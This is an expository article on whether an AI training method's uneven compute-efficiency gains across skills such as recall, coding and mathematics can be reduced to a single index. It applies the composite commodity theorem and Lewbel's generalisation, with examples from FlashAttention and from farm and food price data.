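# When Efficiency Gains Across Many AI Skills Can Be Reduced to One Number

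## What a single index of skill gains would have to do

Effective compute measures the size of an AI training run in a way that accounts for better methods as well as bigger machines. To train a language model, a computer adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts a large body of text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard estimate, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a hundred billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

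More compute generally makes a model better, and so does a better method, such as a new network design or cleaner training text. Researchers usually report a better method by how much compute it saves, and usually give one figure for the whole model. But a method that halves the compute needed for one skill may cut the compute needed for another to a tenth, and then it is unclear what the single figure refers to.

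A skill is a kind of task on which researchers can measure a model's performance separately, such as factual recall, coding or mathematics. Roberts and colleagues define a dataset as quantifying a skill if scores on it correlate with the ability to perform that skill. Several datasets can measure the same skill, and one dataset can involve more than one skill, so anyone listing skills has to choose how finely to divide them.

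### The curve that shifts left

The gain in a skill, also called the compute multiplier, is how many times more training compute an old method needs than a new one to reach the same level of that skill. If the old method needs 10²⁴ operations to solve half the problems on a mathematics test and the new one needs 10²³, the gain in mathematics at that level is 10. On a graph of skill level against training compute, each method has a rising curve, and the better method's curve lies further left because it reaches each level with less compute. If the compute axis is logarithmic, equal distances along it represent equal ratios, so the horizontal gap between the curves at a given level shows the gain.

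Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give a recipe for measuring it:

1. Train a model with compute C without the improvement and record its performance.
2. Record the performance of a model with the same compute C and the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match it.
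4. Divide C′ by C.

This was devised for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, but it works equally well for training methods.

The research organisation Epoch AI defines effective compute in its Gradient Updates newsletter as the gain times the actual training compute, so a run of 10²³ operations with a gain of 10 counts as 10²⁴. It also points out that this assumes parallel curves. If the curves are not parallel, the gain changes with the amount of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical gain that grows from twofold at 10¹⁵ operations to a thousandfold at 10²⁵, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most past progress to a scale-dependent change. The old method may also be unable to reach some levels with any amount of compute, and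 at those levels the gain has no finite value.

Single figures are common nonetheless. Epoch AI's best guess for progress in training is about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known estimates: a halving of the required compute every eight months, a gain of about 4× a year, and a gain of about 3× a year. The post argues that these estimates describe different things, even though they look like independent confirmation of one rate. The 3× figure is indeed about the operations needed to run a model, whereas the other two are about training.

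An older example has a similar weakness. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that their approach is sensitive to the choice of benchmark and threshold. OpenAI, which published the analysis, expected similar rates of progress mainly on similar tasks.

### Three skills, three gains

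Suppose a new training method has a gain of g1 = 2 in factual recall, g2 = 5 in coding and g3 = 10 in mathematics, and assume for now that these gains are the same at every amount of compute.

Measured gains can be about as uneven. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, let models look up passages from their own training data while answering exam questions. They worked out how many times as much training compute a model without the lookup would need to score as well. Averaged over five model sizes, the multiplier was 2.44 for humanities questions, 3.42 for social sciences, 5.78 for science and mathematics, and 8.96 for the remaining subjects. For the whole exam it was 4.66, nearly double the humanities figure and about half the highest one. Lookup changes how a model answers, not how it trains, so this is only analogous to the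 running example. The spread can be far wider. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900-fold in following instructions and none on many other language tests.

### What "without loss" can mean

A scalar index is a single number meant to represent a list of per-skill gains. People who ask whether gains of 2, 5 and 10 can be reduced to one number without loss may mean any of three things.

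They may want a number that does not depend on the weights, meaning the relative importance the index gives to each skill. With equal weights, the ordinary average of the three gains is 5.67. With 80% of the weight on factual recall and 10% on each of the others, it is 3.1. The kind of average also matters. With equal weights, the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is 4.64, and the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) is 3.75. Every choice of weights gives the same number only if g1 = g2 = g3, because putting all the weight on one skill makes the index equal that skill's gain. This requirement is severe, but when it is met, nobody has to defend a set of weights.

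A particular user may only want to know, from the number alone, what the new method is worth to them. That requires a valuation, a function that turns a list of skill levels or task outputs into one measure of worth. Suppose one model scores 60, 40 and 20 out of 100 in recall, coding and mathematics, and another scores 50, 40 and 40. A user who weights the skills 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 values the models at 46 and 45, and so prefers the first. With the weights reversed, the values are 34 and 42, and the user prefers the second.

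Any valuation that rises smoothly with every skill determines a single gain, G, for the user who holds it. If the new method trains a model with compute C, the old method needs compute GC to produce a model the user likes just as well. At 2C, the old method matches the new model in recall but trails it in coding and mathematics. At 10C, it matches the new model in mathematics and leads in the other two. The user must therefore be indifferent between the old method's model and the new one at some compute between 2C and 10C, so G is between 2 and 10. Someone who wants a model almost entirely for software has a G near 5, and someone who wants it for mathematics has one near 10.

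So a single number exists, but it is specific to its user. Davidson and colleagues similarly warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not be as useful overall as five times the training compute. Price statisticians have the same problem. The International Monetary Fund's *Introduction, Overview, and Basic Steps for CPI Development*, a manual chapter on consumer price indices, says one index is unlikely to serve every use equally well. Some countries compile several, and an index for adjusting pensions may weight prices by pensioner households' spending.

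Analysts often also need a stable function of the gains that can replace the full list in later work. A forecaster might put effective compute into an equation for the speed of AI research without looking at the separate skills again. This is safe only if any two lists with the same index value have the same consequences. Gains of 2, 5 and 10 have the same geometric mean as gains of 10, 5 and 2, but a laboratory that automates its research is unlikely to treat a tenfold gain in mathematics and a tenfold gain in factual recall as interchangeable. The function must also stay the same as methods change and training runs grow. Otherwise, a user could calculate a correct G each year but would have no function to forecast with.

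In a July review of capability metrics, the AI evaluator METR (2026) describes a case in which one efficiency number would be enough. If each new generation of AI agents could reach every score on a task with the same fraction of the money, time or tokens that the previous generation needed, the whole curve of score against spending would shift left by a single factor, which would be a "sufficient statistic" for ability. METR sees some reason to doubt that this happens, because new models seem to make their largest difference at high spending, where they reach scores that were almost impossible for earlier models however much they spent.

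A lossy index can still be useful. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) place 179 models on one capability scale, which they use to make forecasts and estimate efficiency gains. They write that a single number does not cleanly capture a model's capabilities, but they use one to see how far the simplest approach would go.

### A gain as a price cut

Economists have worked on a similar problem for about a century, because a price index also combines many changes into one number. The compute a skill requires acts like its price. A gain of 2 halves the compute needed for factual recall, and a gain of 10 cuts the compute needed for mathematics by 90%. Developers already talk about gains roughly in this way. The blog post *Compute Multipliers* (2023) estimates that a 5% improvement could save a company with 4,000 graphics processors $5 million, which it could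 take as fewer chips, faster training or a larger and better model.

The analogy has a limit that matters for nearly everything that follows. A shopper divides a budget among goods, so money spent on bread is not available for shoes. A training run, however, produces all its skills together from the same compute, much as a sheep produces both wool and mutton.

Working time has to be divided among tasks. In a note from May, METR (2026) considers a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), each of which takes an hour. If AI halves the time for a pull request and the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests. In *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to the note, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) require that the hours for all the tasks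 add up to no more than the hours in the day. Inference compute, which is used to run a finished model, is subject to the same kind of constraint, since operations used on one user's question are not available for another's.

Training compute cannot be summed across skills in this way, because a single run produces all of them. Suppose that 100 units of compute under the old method give a certain level of recall, coding and mathematics, and that the new method reaches those levels with 50, 20 and 10 units respectively. If each skill needed its own run, the total would fall from 300 units to 80, a 3.75-fold reduction. But because one run produces all three, matching the old model in every skill takes 50 units, the largest of the three requirements, and the reduction is only twofold. That 50-unit run also raises coding and mathematics to levels that the old method would need 250 and 500 units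 to reach.

A laboratory can, however, favor some skills to some extent through its choice of training text. Roberts and colleagues trained small models on mixtures in which the share of code ranged from about 11% to 82%. Increasing the share of code improved results on coding tests more than moving up to the next compute level in their experiments did with the standard mixture. A larger share of code leaves a smaller share for other text. Once the laboratory has fixed the mixture, though, the same training run produces every skill.

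### How skills combine

How much an index can do depends on two properties of the valuation. The first is whether it is homothetic, meaning that its trade-offs depend only on the proportions of the items, not their overall scale. For example, METR supposes that its engineer's output is worth the square root of the product of documents and pull requests. One more document is then worth about two pull requests at the margin, whether the engineer produces 4 documents and 8 pull requests or 40 and 80. A user who cares mostly about factual recall in weak models and mostly about mathematics in strong ones does not have a homothetic valuation, because the rate at which they would trade one skill for the other changes with the model's overall level.

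The way skills are valued together affects whether G stays the same as models grow. Cunningham and Whitfill prove that if doubling every output doubles the total value, the measured improvement is the same whether one starts from the old level of output or the new one. Something similar holds for training if each skill's level is expressed as its own effective compute, which is 2C, 5C and 10C in the running example. A homothetic valuation then gives the same G at every C. If the valuation isn't homothetic, G can change as C grows even though the three gains stay the same.

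The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one task or skill replaces another. For small changes, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two quantities rises when their relative price falls by one percent. METR's engineer has an elasticity of one, because the ratio of pull requests to documents doubles when the relative price of a pull request halves. If the elasticity were zero, the engineer would keep the two in fixed proportions. An infinite elasticity would make pull requests and documents perfect substitutes, and the engineer would stop writing documents.

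The elasticity can have a very large effect on a total. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, a draft by Cunningham (2026), considers a fivefold speed-up on work that fills 10% of a person's time. Output rises by 8.7% if the elasticity is zero, 17.5% if it is one, 40% if it is two and 400% if it is infinite.

In training, the elasticity describes only how far strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another, because there is no budget to reallocate among skills. The table shows the gain for the running example, where the three skills are equally important and each level is measured in effective compute. In the divided case, the old method starts with a third of the compute on each skill.

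| Elasticity of substitution | Compute divided among skills | One run produces all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.75 | 2 |
| One | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Infinite | 10 | 5.67 |

If the skills are perfect substitutes, a budget that can be divided among them goes entirely to mathematics and gets the full tenfold gain. A training run can't be concentrated on one skill this way, so its gain is the plain average of the three skills' gains. If the elasticity of substitution is zero, the run's gain equals that of its least improved skill.

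### Two routes to an index

Diewert (1980), in *Aggregation Problems in the Measurement of Capital*, describes two methods as the most general justifications for treating many goods as one. The first uses the composite commodity theorem, under which a group of goods behaves like a single commodity if their prices always change in the same proportion. This method requires almost no assumptions about technology or people's tastes. The second allows prices to change in any way but requires the goods to be separable, meaning that trade-offs within the group do not depend on anything outside it.

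For skills, the corresponding choice is between restricting how the gains move and restricting how the skills combine. Researchers can check how the gains move by training models with both methods and comparing the curves. How the skills combine depends on what people do with the models, so researchers can't determine it from training experiments.

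## The same gain on every skill: the composite commodity theorem

When a new training method produces the same gain in every skill, that gain is the index, and nobody has to choose weights or a type of average. This follows from the composite commodity theorem, which economists developed in the 1930s and still use to justify plotting the demand for one good against "everything else" on a two-dimensional graph.

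### One price for many goods

Leontief observed in *Composite Commodities and the Problem of Index Numbers* (*Econometrica*, Volume 4, Issue 1, 1936) that monetary theory treated whole classes of goods as if each had a quantity and a price as definite as those of a single good. Three years later, in *Value and Capital*, Hicks explained when economists may do this. Economists count potatoes as one good even though a shopper may roast some and boil the rest. They can also treat the money the shopper keeps for everything except bread as one good, as long as the other goods keep the same prices relative to one another, because the money then converts into them on fixed terms. Hicks's mathematical appendix proves that economists can treat any group of goods as one good if all its prices rise or fall by the same percentage.

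Hicks did not define the group's price or quantity, but *On the Extension of the Concept of a Commodity* (Aoyama, 1943) defined both. Suppose a packet of coffee costs $4 and a packet of tea costs $2. The group's quantity is 4 times the number of packets of coffee plus 2 times the number of packets of tea, so three packets of coffee and five of tea make 22 units. The group's price starts at 1. If both drinks' prices rise by 50%, the group's price rises to 1.5, and the same 22 units cost $33.

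The shortest proof uses the expenditure function, e(p, u), which is the least a consumer can spend at prices p to reach satisfaction level u. Suppose every price changes by a factor of λ.

1. A bundle of goods that used to cost p·x now costs λp·x, whatever it contains.
2. The bundles that give satisfaction u are the same as before, because prices do not affect tastes.
3. If every cost on a list changes by the same factor, the cheapest item stays the cheapest. Therefore e(λp, u) = λe(p, u).

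None of these steps depends on what the consumer likes. They hold whether coffee and tea are near-perfect substitutes or the consumer insists on one of each.

The argument also works when only some prices move together. Let z be the amounts of the goods outside the group and q their prices, so total spending is q·z + λ(p·x). Let X = p·x be the group's cost at the original prices. Spending is then q·z + λX, as if the shopper bought the outside goods and X units of a single good at price λ. How much the shopper values X depends on the best way to divide it among the goods in the group.

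In *An Expository Note on the Composite Commodity Theorem*, Carter (1990) finds this proof elegant but not very enlightening for students, and so splits the shopper's decision into two steps. The shopper first decides how much to spend on the group, then how to divide that sum among the goods in it. The division may well depend on what else the shopper buys, since someone with a lot of bread may want more butter and less rice. This doesn't matter as long as the relative price of butter and rice stays fixed. The theorem therefore does not need separable preferences, and the group can be of any size.

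The theorem requires the price changes to be proportional. Minagawa and Upmann (2016), in *Price Effects on Compound Commodities*, study what happens when a common cost, such as a tax or a transport charge, adds the same amount to every price. If ordinary apples cost $1 and fine apples $2, a $1 shipping charge on each raises the prices to $2 and $3. Fine apples then cost one and a half times as much as ordinary ones instead of twice as much, so the theorem no longer applies.

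### Why every user gets the same answer

With compute C, the old method reaches level sᵢ(C) in skill i. If the new method has a gain of gᵢ in that skill, it reaches sᵢ(gᵢC) with the same compute. When every gain equals g, the new method's levels in recall, coding and mathematics are s₁(gC), s₂(gC) and s₃(gC), the same levels the old method reaches with compute gC. The new model trained with compute C and the old model trained with compute gC therefore have the same skill profile, meaning the same list of levels, so any valuation must rank them equally.

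Suppose the common gain is 4, and the old method scores 60, 40 and 20 in the three skills after 4 × 10²³ operations. The new method gets the same scores with 10²³ operations. A user with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 values both models at 46, and a user with the weights reversed values both at 34. Both users agree that the gain is 4.

The gain is still 4 at every size if the valuation is not homothetic, so a user's priorities can change as models get stronger. The gain is also the same whether one run produces all the skills or a laboratory divides its compute among separate runs. With separate runs, the old method can use 4C of compute to produce any set of skill levels that the new method can produce with C.

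Skills with the same efficiency gain can still improve by different amounts in score. Four times the compute might raise recall from 50 to 60 and mathematics from 5 to 20, because the two skills respond differently to compute. The common gain can also vary with the size of the run. If it is 3 in small runs and 5 in large ones, one number can still replace the list of gains at each size, but not across all sizes.

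### When users disagree

The converse holds too. If every possible valuation gives the same answer, the gains must be equal, because a user who cares about only one skill gets that skill's gain. Users who give every skill some weight can get arbitrarily close to that gain. With gains of 2, 4 and 16, an arithmetic average with 99% of the weight on the first skill and the rest split equally is 2.08. With 99% on the third, it is 15.87.

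Agreement between a few users proves much less. With the same gains, a user who cares only about the second skill gets 4, and so does a user who ignores that skill and takes an arithmetic average weighted 6/7 on the first and 1/7 on the third. They agree by coincidence, and a small change in any of the gains would end the agreement.

Even when the gains are unequal, G lies between the smallest gain, g_min, and the largest, g_max, provided that a single run produces every skill and the valuation rises smoothly with each of them. The argument is the same one that placed G between 2 and 10 in the running example. With compute g_min·C, the old method does no better than the new model in any skill, and with g_max·C it does at least as well in every skill.

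Narrowing this range requires knowing something about the valuation, because users who care about only one skill are at its ends. Where people divide their working time among tasks, the share of time spent on each task can narrow the range.

| Gains | Smallest | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 4, 16 | 2 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 16 |

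The limits hold only if the user wants more of every skill. Suppose a user values coding but regards skill at breaking into computer systems as a danger. A model's value to this user is three times its coding level minus its break-in level, both measured in effective compute. An old model with compute C is worth 3C − C = 2C. If the new method has a gain of 2 in coding and 16 in breaking in, a new model with the same compute is worth 6C − 16C = −10C. Every old model has a positive value, so no amount of compute makes an old model equivalent to the new one, and G does not exist. When the gains are equal, G exists even for a user who wants less of a skill. If both gains are 4, the new model is worth 12C − 4C = 8C, the same as an old model with four times the compute.

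### The same path, reached sooner

We can also picture this condition on a graph with one axis for each skill, where each model is a point. As compute grows, the old method's models trace a path. If the new method has the same gain on every skill, its models lie on that path, each further along than the old model with the same compute. If the gains differ, the new model generally lies off the path. For instance, with a gain of 2 in recall and 16 in mathematics, the new model is better at mathematics than an old model with the same recall.

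Conversely, if the new model coincides with a point on the old path, the gain in every skill is the compute at that point divided by the compute the new model used.

A researcher can check this without knowing what the skills are worth, and the result doesn't depend on the units of the tests. Replacing a percentage score with its logarithm bends the path, but it moves the new model's point in the same way, so a point on the path stays on it. "The old method" must mean a fixed recipe, because a laboratory that changes the mixture of training text as its runs grow traces a different path.

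### Faster software, same network

Some improvements satisfy the condition by construction, because they speed up the calculation without changing the trained network. A well-known example is a program for attention, the part of a language model that relates the tokens in a text to one another. Attention gives every pair of tokens a score and turns the scores into weights, which determine how much information passes from one token to another. A network does this calculation many times for each text, and with 1,024 tokens, each calculation produces about a million scores.

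Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) noticed in *FlashAttention* that standard software spent much of its time moving these scores. It wrote the whole table to the graphics processor's large main memory, read it back to compute the weights, and then wrote the weights to main memory too. Each processor also has small memories on the chip, which are roughly ten times as fast but can't hold the table. FlashAttention therefore works through the table in blocks that fit on the chip and never stores the whole table.

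The difficulty is that each weight depends on all the scores in its row. To get the weights, the software subtracts the row's largest score from each score to keep the numbers manageable, raises e to the power of each result, and divides by the row's total. FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and a running total, and corrects the total whenever it finds a larger score. For example, a row with the scores 1, 3, 2 and 5 can be split into two blocks. In the first block, the maximum is 3 and the total is e⁻² + 1 = 1.135. The second block raises the maximum to 5, so the software multiplies the old total by e⁻², which gives 0.154, and adds e⁻³ + 1 = 1.050. The new total is 1.203, the same as if it had processed all four scores at once. Dao and colleagues prove that the procedure returns exactly the standard output.

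In one test on a medium-sized version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time for attention fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The number of arithmetic operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, because recalculating the scores during training was quicker than storing them. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token doesn't change. The gain therefore appears only if compute is measured in processor time or money, as it is in the rest of this example, rather than in operations.

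Attention is only part of the work of training, so the whole run speeds up by less than attention does. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 about three times as fast as a standard implementation. A laboratory that needed 30 days for a run can do it in 10, using the same settings and the same text in the same order. It gets the same network, with the same recall, coding and mathematics, so the gain is 3 in every skill, including skills nobody has tested. A cheaper processor that performs the same calculation would have the same effect.

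The networks do differ slightly, because computers round numbers and adding them in a different order changes the last digits. If the rounding errors favor no particular skill, the expected profile is the same and the argument still holds. But rounding is not always harmless. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) analyses failures of training runs that use flash attention with low-precision numbers.

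Recent versions use more approximations. FlashAttention-4 is designed for Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia processors that doubled the speed of matrix multiplication without speeding up exponentials as much. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), FlashAttention-4 replaces the processor's exponential function with polynomial approximations. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a program that also approximates the exponential, and reports 7.3% more throughput than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 test cases. Both programs still take every relevant pair of tokens into account, and for most purposes it is reasonable to treat their gains as equal across skills. However, this now depends on assuming that the approximation errors are small, and no longer follows from a proof.

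The assumption is much weaker for software that deliberately leaves things out. Dao and colleagues also built a version that skips blocks of the table and runs two to four times as fast as FlashAttention. Skipping pairs could easily do more harm to a skill that depends on distant parts of a text than to simple factual recall. *FLAMIA* (2026) instead represents numbers in part of the attention calculation with only 4 bits. Either change produces a different network, so researchers have to measure the gain in each skill.

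### When savings depend on the length of the text

Even an exact speed-up can give unequal gains if skills need texts of different lengths. Doubling a text's length quadruples the work of attention but only doubles most of the other work, so attention takes a larger share of training time on longer texts. Suppose attention takes 10% of the time on short texts and 60% on long ones, and new software makes attention four times as fast. Training then takes 92.5% of the old time on short texts, a gain of 1.08, and 55% on long texts, a gain of 1.82. If factual recall needs only short texts and analysing contracts needs long ones, a laboratory that trains a separate model for each skill gets the smaller gain on recall and the larger one on contracts.

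A single run with a fixed recipe still has just one efficiency gain. If the old run spent 90 hours on short texts and 10 on long ones, the new run takes 83.25 and 5.5 hours, or 88.75 instead of 100 in total. Because the network is the same, the gain is 1.13 for both recall and contracts.

But the laboratory may not want to keep the recipe fixed. Long texts have become relatively cheap to process, which gives it a reason to use more of them, and its models leave the old path if it does. FlashAttention had this effect almost at once. It needs much less memory for long texts, and Dao and colleagues used this to train on texts that had been impractical before. Accuracy in classifying long documents rose by 6.4 points. On Path-X, a test that requires a network to process sequences of 16,000 elements, earlier Transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) had done no better than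 chance. Theirs reached 61.4% accuracy, so a threefold speed-up does not describe the result.

The same thing can happen when people use a finished model, where fixed overhead also matters. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), which uses AI coding agents to write attention software, reports a twofold speed-up over FlashAttention-4 on a set of very short calculations. Most of the speed-up comes from avoiding the time FlashAttention-4 takes to start each calculation, and the calculations themselves run at nearly the same speed. Like removing a fixed shipping charge from apples, saving a fixed start-up time makes a large difference to a short job but very little to a long one.

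The gain in training may also differ from the gain in use. Language models generally use causal attention, in which each token draws only on earlier ones. For this kind of attention, Stashuk and colleagues' software is 8.0% faster than FlashAttention-4 in the backward pass, which only training requires, but 1.5% slower in the forward pass, which a finished model also needs. A company could therefore save money on training and lose a little of it when customers send long prompts.

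### Groups of skills

The theorem is useful even when the gains are not all equal. Suppose a new method has a gain of 3 in grammar, reading and translation, and a gain of 8 in coding and mathematics. With compute C, the new model's language skills match those the old method reaches with 3C, and its technical skills match those the old method reaches with 8C. Those two amounts determine all five skill levels, so any way of valuing the five skills is also a way of valuing the two amounts. As with Carter's shopper, the user's trade-offs inside a group may depend on skills outside it. The language skills still form a group even if someone values translation more when the model can also code.

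*Properties of Demand Functions for Linear Consumption Aggregates* (Aasness, 1990) uses groups of goods in this way to study taxes. If a government cuts value-added tax on all food, food prices fall by the same proportion, and one group price can stand for all of them. But it matters how the group's quantity is measured. In one of Aasness's examples, people may buy more kilograms of bread when bread prices rise, even after they are compensated for the lost income, although the group quantity defined by the theorem does not rise.

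Skills are simpler in this respect because a single effective compute determines the level of every skill in the group, whereas shoppers can change the mix of breads they buy. Any test whose score rises with that compute therefore indicates the level of all the skills, so an accurate reading test would be enough to estimate the gain in grammar and translation too.

A group of skills that works for comparing two methods may fail for a third. If the third method has a gain of 3 in grammar and reading but 5 in translation, translation has to be measured separately. Hicks likewise noted that the goods that make up a "commodity" may vary with the problem. Skills also don't always fall neatly into groups, since a mathematics problem in words requires reading as well as calculation. For goods, *Relaxing Hicks-Leontief price aggregation by allowing overlapping groups of goods* extends the theorem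 so that one good can belong to several groups, which greatly weakens the restrictions on relative prices.

The prices of real goods rarely move in exact proportion. Gibson and Kim note that tests on prices over time generally reject exact proportionality. Lewbel (1996) showed that economists can still combine goods when the departures from it resemble well-behaved random errors.

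## Gains that are nearly the same: Lewbel's theorem and farm output

The generalised composite commodity theorem in Lewbel's *Aggregation without Separability* (1996) allows the prices in a group to drift apart as long as the gaps between them are unrelated to the group's overall price level. For skills, it would let one index stand for unequal gains, provided that the differences between them are unrelated to the overall gain.

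### Averaging over the deviations

Let R be the logarithm of a group's price index. The log price of each good i in the group is then R + ρᵢ, where ρᵢ is the good's deviation. If coffee costs 10% more than the index, its deviation is log 1.1. Under the exact theorem of Hicks and Leontief, the deviations never change. Lewbel lets them vary, but their distribution must not depend on the group indices or shoppers' income. Van Eenoo (1998) points out in *Theoretically Valid Aggregates in the Absence of Homothetic Preferences* that the exact theorem is a special case, because constant deviations are independent of the indices and income.

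The argument runs as follows, with R now standing for the indices of all the groups.

1. The share of income that a shopper spends on a group depends on every price and on log income z. We can write it as W(R, z, ρ).
2. An economist who sees only R and z can at best predict the average of W over the deviations that occur at those values.
3. Because of independence, the same deviations occur equally often at every R and z. The average is therefore G(R, z) = ∫W(R, z, ρ) dF(ρ), where F is a single fixed distribution.
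4. When R rises, G changes only because W does. G's response to a group's index is therefore the average response to a rise in all the group's prices together.

G also behaves like an ordinary demand function. The average shares it gives add up to one because the groups' shares add up to one for every set of deviations. Doubling all prices and income leaves G unchanged because it changes none of the shares being averaged.

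A third property, Slutsky symmetry, is harder to preserve. It requires that, when shoppers are compensated for price changes, a rise in the price of bread affects purchases of milk as much as the same rise in the price of milk affects purchases of bread. The formula multiplies one good's share by the rate at which another's share changes with income, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages, so symmetry may hold only approximately. It holds exactly if tastes are homothetic, because shares then do not depend on income. It also holds exactly in the Almost Ideal Demand System, a widely used model in which each share changes with log income at a constant rate. With only two groups, the first two properties guarantee symmetry. Lewbel lists all these cases as suitable for the theorem, along with the translog, a model built from the logs of prices and their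 products.

Independence also matters in an ordinary regression. Shumway and Davis (2001), in *Does consistent aggregation really matter?*, treat the deviations as omitted variables. Suppose the true share is a + bR + cρ plus random error. If ρ is independent of R, leaving it out makes the predictions less precise but doesn't bias the estimate of b. If instead ρ tends to equal kR, the regression estimates b + ck. With b = −0.05, c = 0.1 and k = 0.5, the estimate is zero, and the economist wrongly concludes that the group's price has no effect on its share.

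### Testing prices that drift

To test the condition, economists calculate each good's deviation in each year and check whether it is related to the group index. But prices drift, and two series that each drift for decades often look correlated even when nothing connects them. Statisticians call this a spurious regression.

The first step is therefore to find out which series drift. In *Aggregation without Separability*, Lin, Davis and Shumway use two tests, one starting from the assumption that a series drifts and the other from the assumption that it doesn't. If neither the deviation nor the index drifts, they calculate an ordinary rank correlation. If both drift, they test for cointegration, meaning that the two series stay close to a fixed relationship in the long run. They regress one series on the other and check whether the remainder drifts. If it does, they count the two series as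 independent. If only one series drifts, they need no further test, because a steady series can't follow a drifting one indefinitely.

This procedure counts a failure to find a relationship as support for grouping, so short or noisy records bias the result toward the theorem. It also tests only for linear relationships, as Liu and Shumway (2004) acknowledge in *Testing aggregation consistency across geography and commodities*.

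A group with many goods raises the opposite problem, because some of its tests will fail by chance. Liu and Shumway handle this with a joint test. They sort the n p-values from smallest to largest and reject the group if, for any j, the j-th p-value is at most j/n times the chosen significance level. With ten tests and a 10% level, one p-value of 0.01 or two of 0.02 is enough to reject the group.

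### How many farm outputs?

Economists often model a country's agriculture as if it produced a single good. Lin and colleagues tested this assumption with annual prices for 68 American products from 1949 to 1991 and 50 Mexican products from 1966 to 1991. Earlier separability tests had not supported grouping the products into fewer than 11 categories in either country. By also accepting groups that met Lewbel's condition, they reduced the number to four in the United States and five in Mexico.

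| Country | Group | Condition met |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Livestock, feed and food grains | Separability |
| United States | Oilseeds and other field crops | Separability |
| United States | Vegetables | Both |
| United States | Fruits and nuts | Lewbel's |
| Mexico | Grains and oilseeds | Separability |
| Mexico | Annual crops and vegetables | Separability |
| Mexico | Other perennial crops | Both |
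| Mexico | Livestock | Lewbel's |
| Mexico | Fruits | Lewbel's |

Lewbel's theorem was therefore needed for only one of the four American groups. Neither country's outputs could all form one group. The relative prices of about 40 of the 68 American products moved with the overall index.

Those figures come from a conference paper. In the published version, *Aggregation without Separability* (2000), Davis, Lin and Shumway reduce the number of categories to as few as two in each country, which in the United States are crops and livestock. They call the support for a single category ambiguous. They judge the tests in a group jointly, so chance failures matter less, which probably explains much of the difference.

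Liu and Shumway then got a much less favorable result from 37 years of data on 11 western American states. They compared each product's relative price with the index of every output group, as the theorem requires, and described the earlier procedure as partial and less powerful. Livestock and crops each failed in nine states. But of 33 groups of labor, capital or materials, 26 passed, six gave ambiguous results and one failed. When they divided Washington's outputs into six smaller groups, only dairy and "other crops" passed.

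The number of groups that farm data can justify therefore depends heavily on the test, so treating four, five or two as a fact about agriculture would be unwise.

### Bread, beef and rice

Tests on food have mostly supported Lewbel's condition. In *The Generalized Composite Commodity Theorem and Food Demand Estimation*, Reed, Levedahl and Hallahan (2004) sorted 19 foods that Americans eat at home into five groups, such as dairy and meat, using quarterly data from 1982 to 2000. Fifteen of the relative prices drifted. They regressed each of these on income and all the group indices at once, and the remainder still drifted in 14 cases. The exception was processed fruit and vegetables, whose test statistic of 5.99 exceeded the threshold of 5.74 for a single test but not the threshold of 6.95 that allows for 15 tests, so the grouping as a whole passed.

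The same groups failed a test for separability, so Lewbel's theorem justified a grouping that the older approach could not. But Reed and colleagues also found that other groupings would have passed the test of Lewbel's condition. Either the theorem permits many ways of grouping food, or that test is too weak to tell good groupings from bad ones.

Studies of meat give mixed results. Reed, Levedahl and Clark (2003), in *Commercial Disappearance and Composite Demand for Food*, found support for treating beef, pork and poultry as three goods, except that the relative price of "other beef" tended to fall when the beef index rose. Davis (1998), in *Testing Aggregation without Separability in Meat Demand*, found less support for grouping meats. According to Van Eenoo, Davis even used cluster analysis, which searches the data for items that move together, but the resulting groups still failed.

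The theorem fails most clearly when prices are compared across places instead of years. *Testing Hicksian Separability Over Space* (Gibson and Kim, 2013) used food prices from nearly 1,600 Vietnamese communes. On average, high-quality rice cost 47% more than low-quality rice in the south, but only 33% more in the north. Vietnam's surplus rice travels from south to north, and the flat shipping cost narrows the percentage gap, as it did for ordinary and fine apples. The deviations therefore depend on the price level. Gibson and Kim rejected both the exact theorem and the generalised one.

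### Good groups, biased prices

Even when the condition holds, the index may be biased. Sarmiento and Just (2006), in *A note on commodity price aggregation bias without separability*, accept that the theorem gives a group demand function consistent with rational choice, but object that it guarantees unbiased price aggregation only in the homothetic translog model.

In that model, shares are linear in log prices, so independent deviations affect only the constant and the random error. Other models contain products of log prices, such as R × log pᵢ. Replacing log pᵢ with R leaves out R × ρᵢ, which can be correlated with R even when ρᵢ is independent of R. Their covariance is the average of ρᵢ multiplied by the variance of R, so it is not zero if, for example, a good costs 20% more than the index on average.

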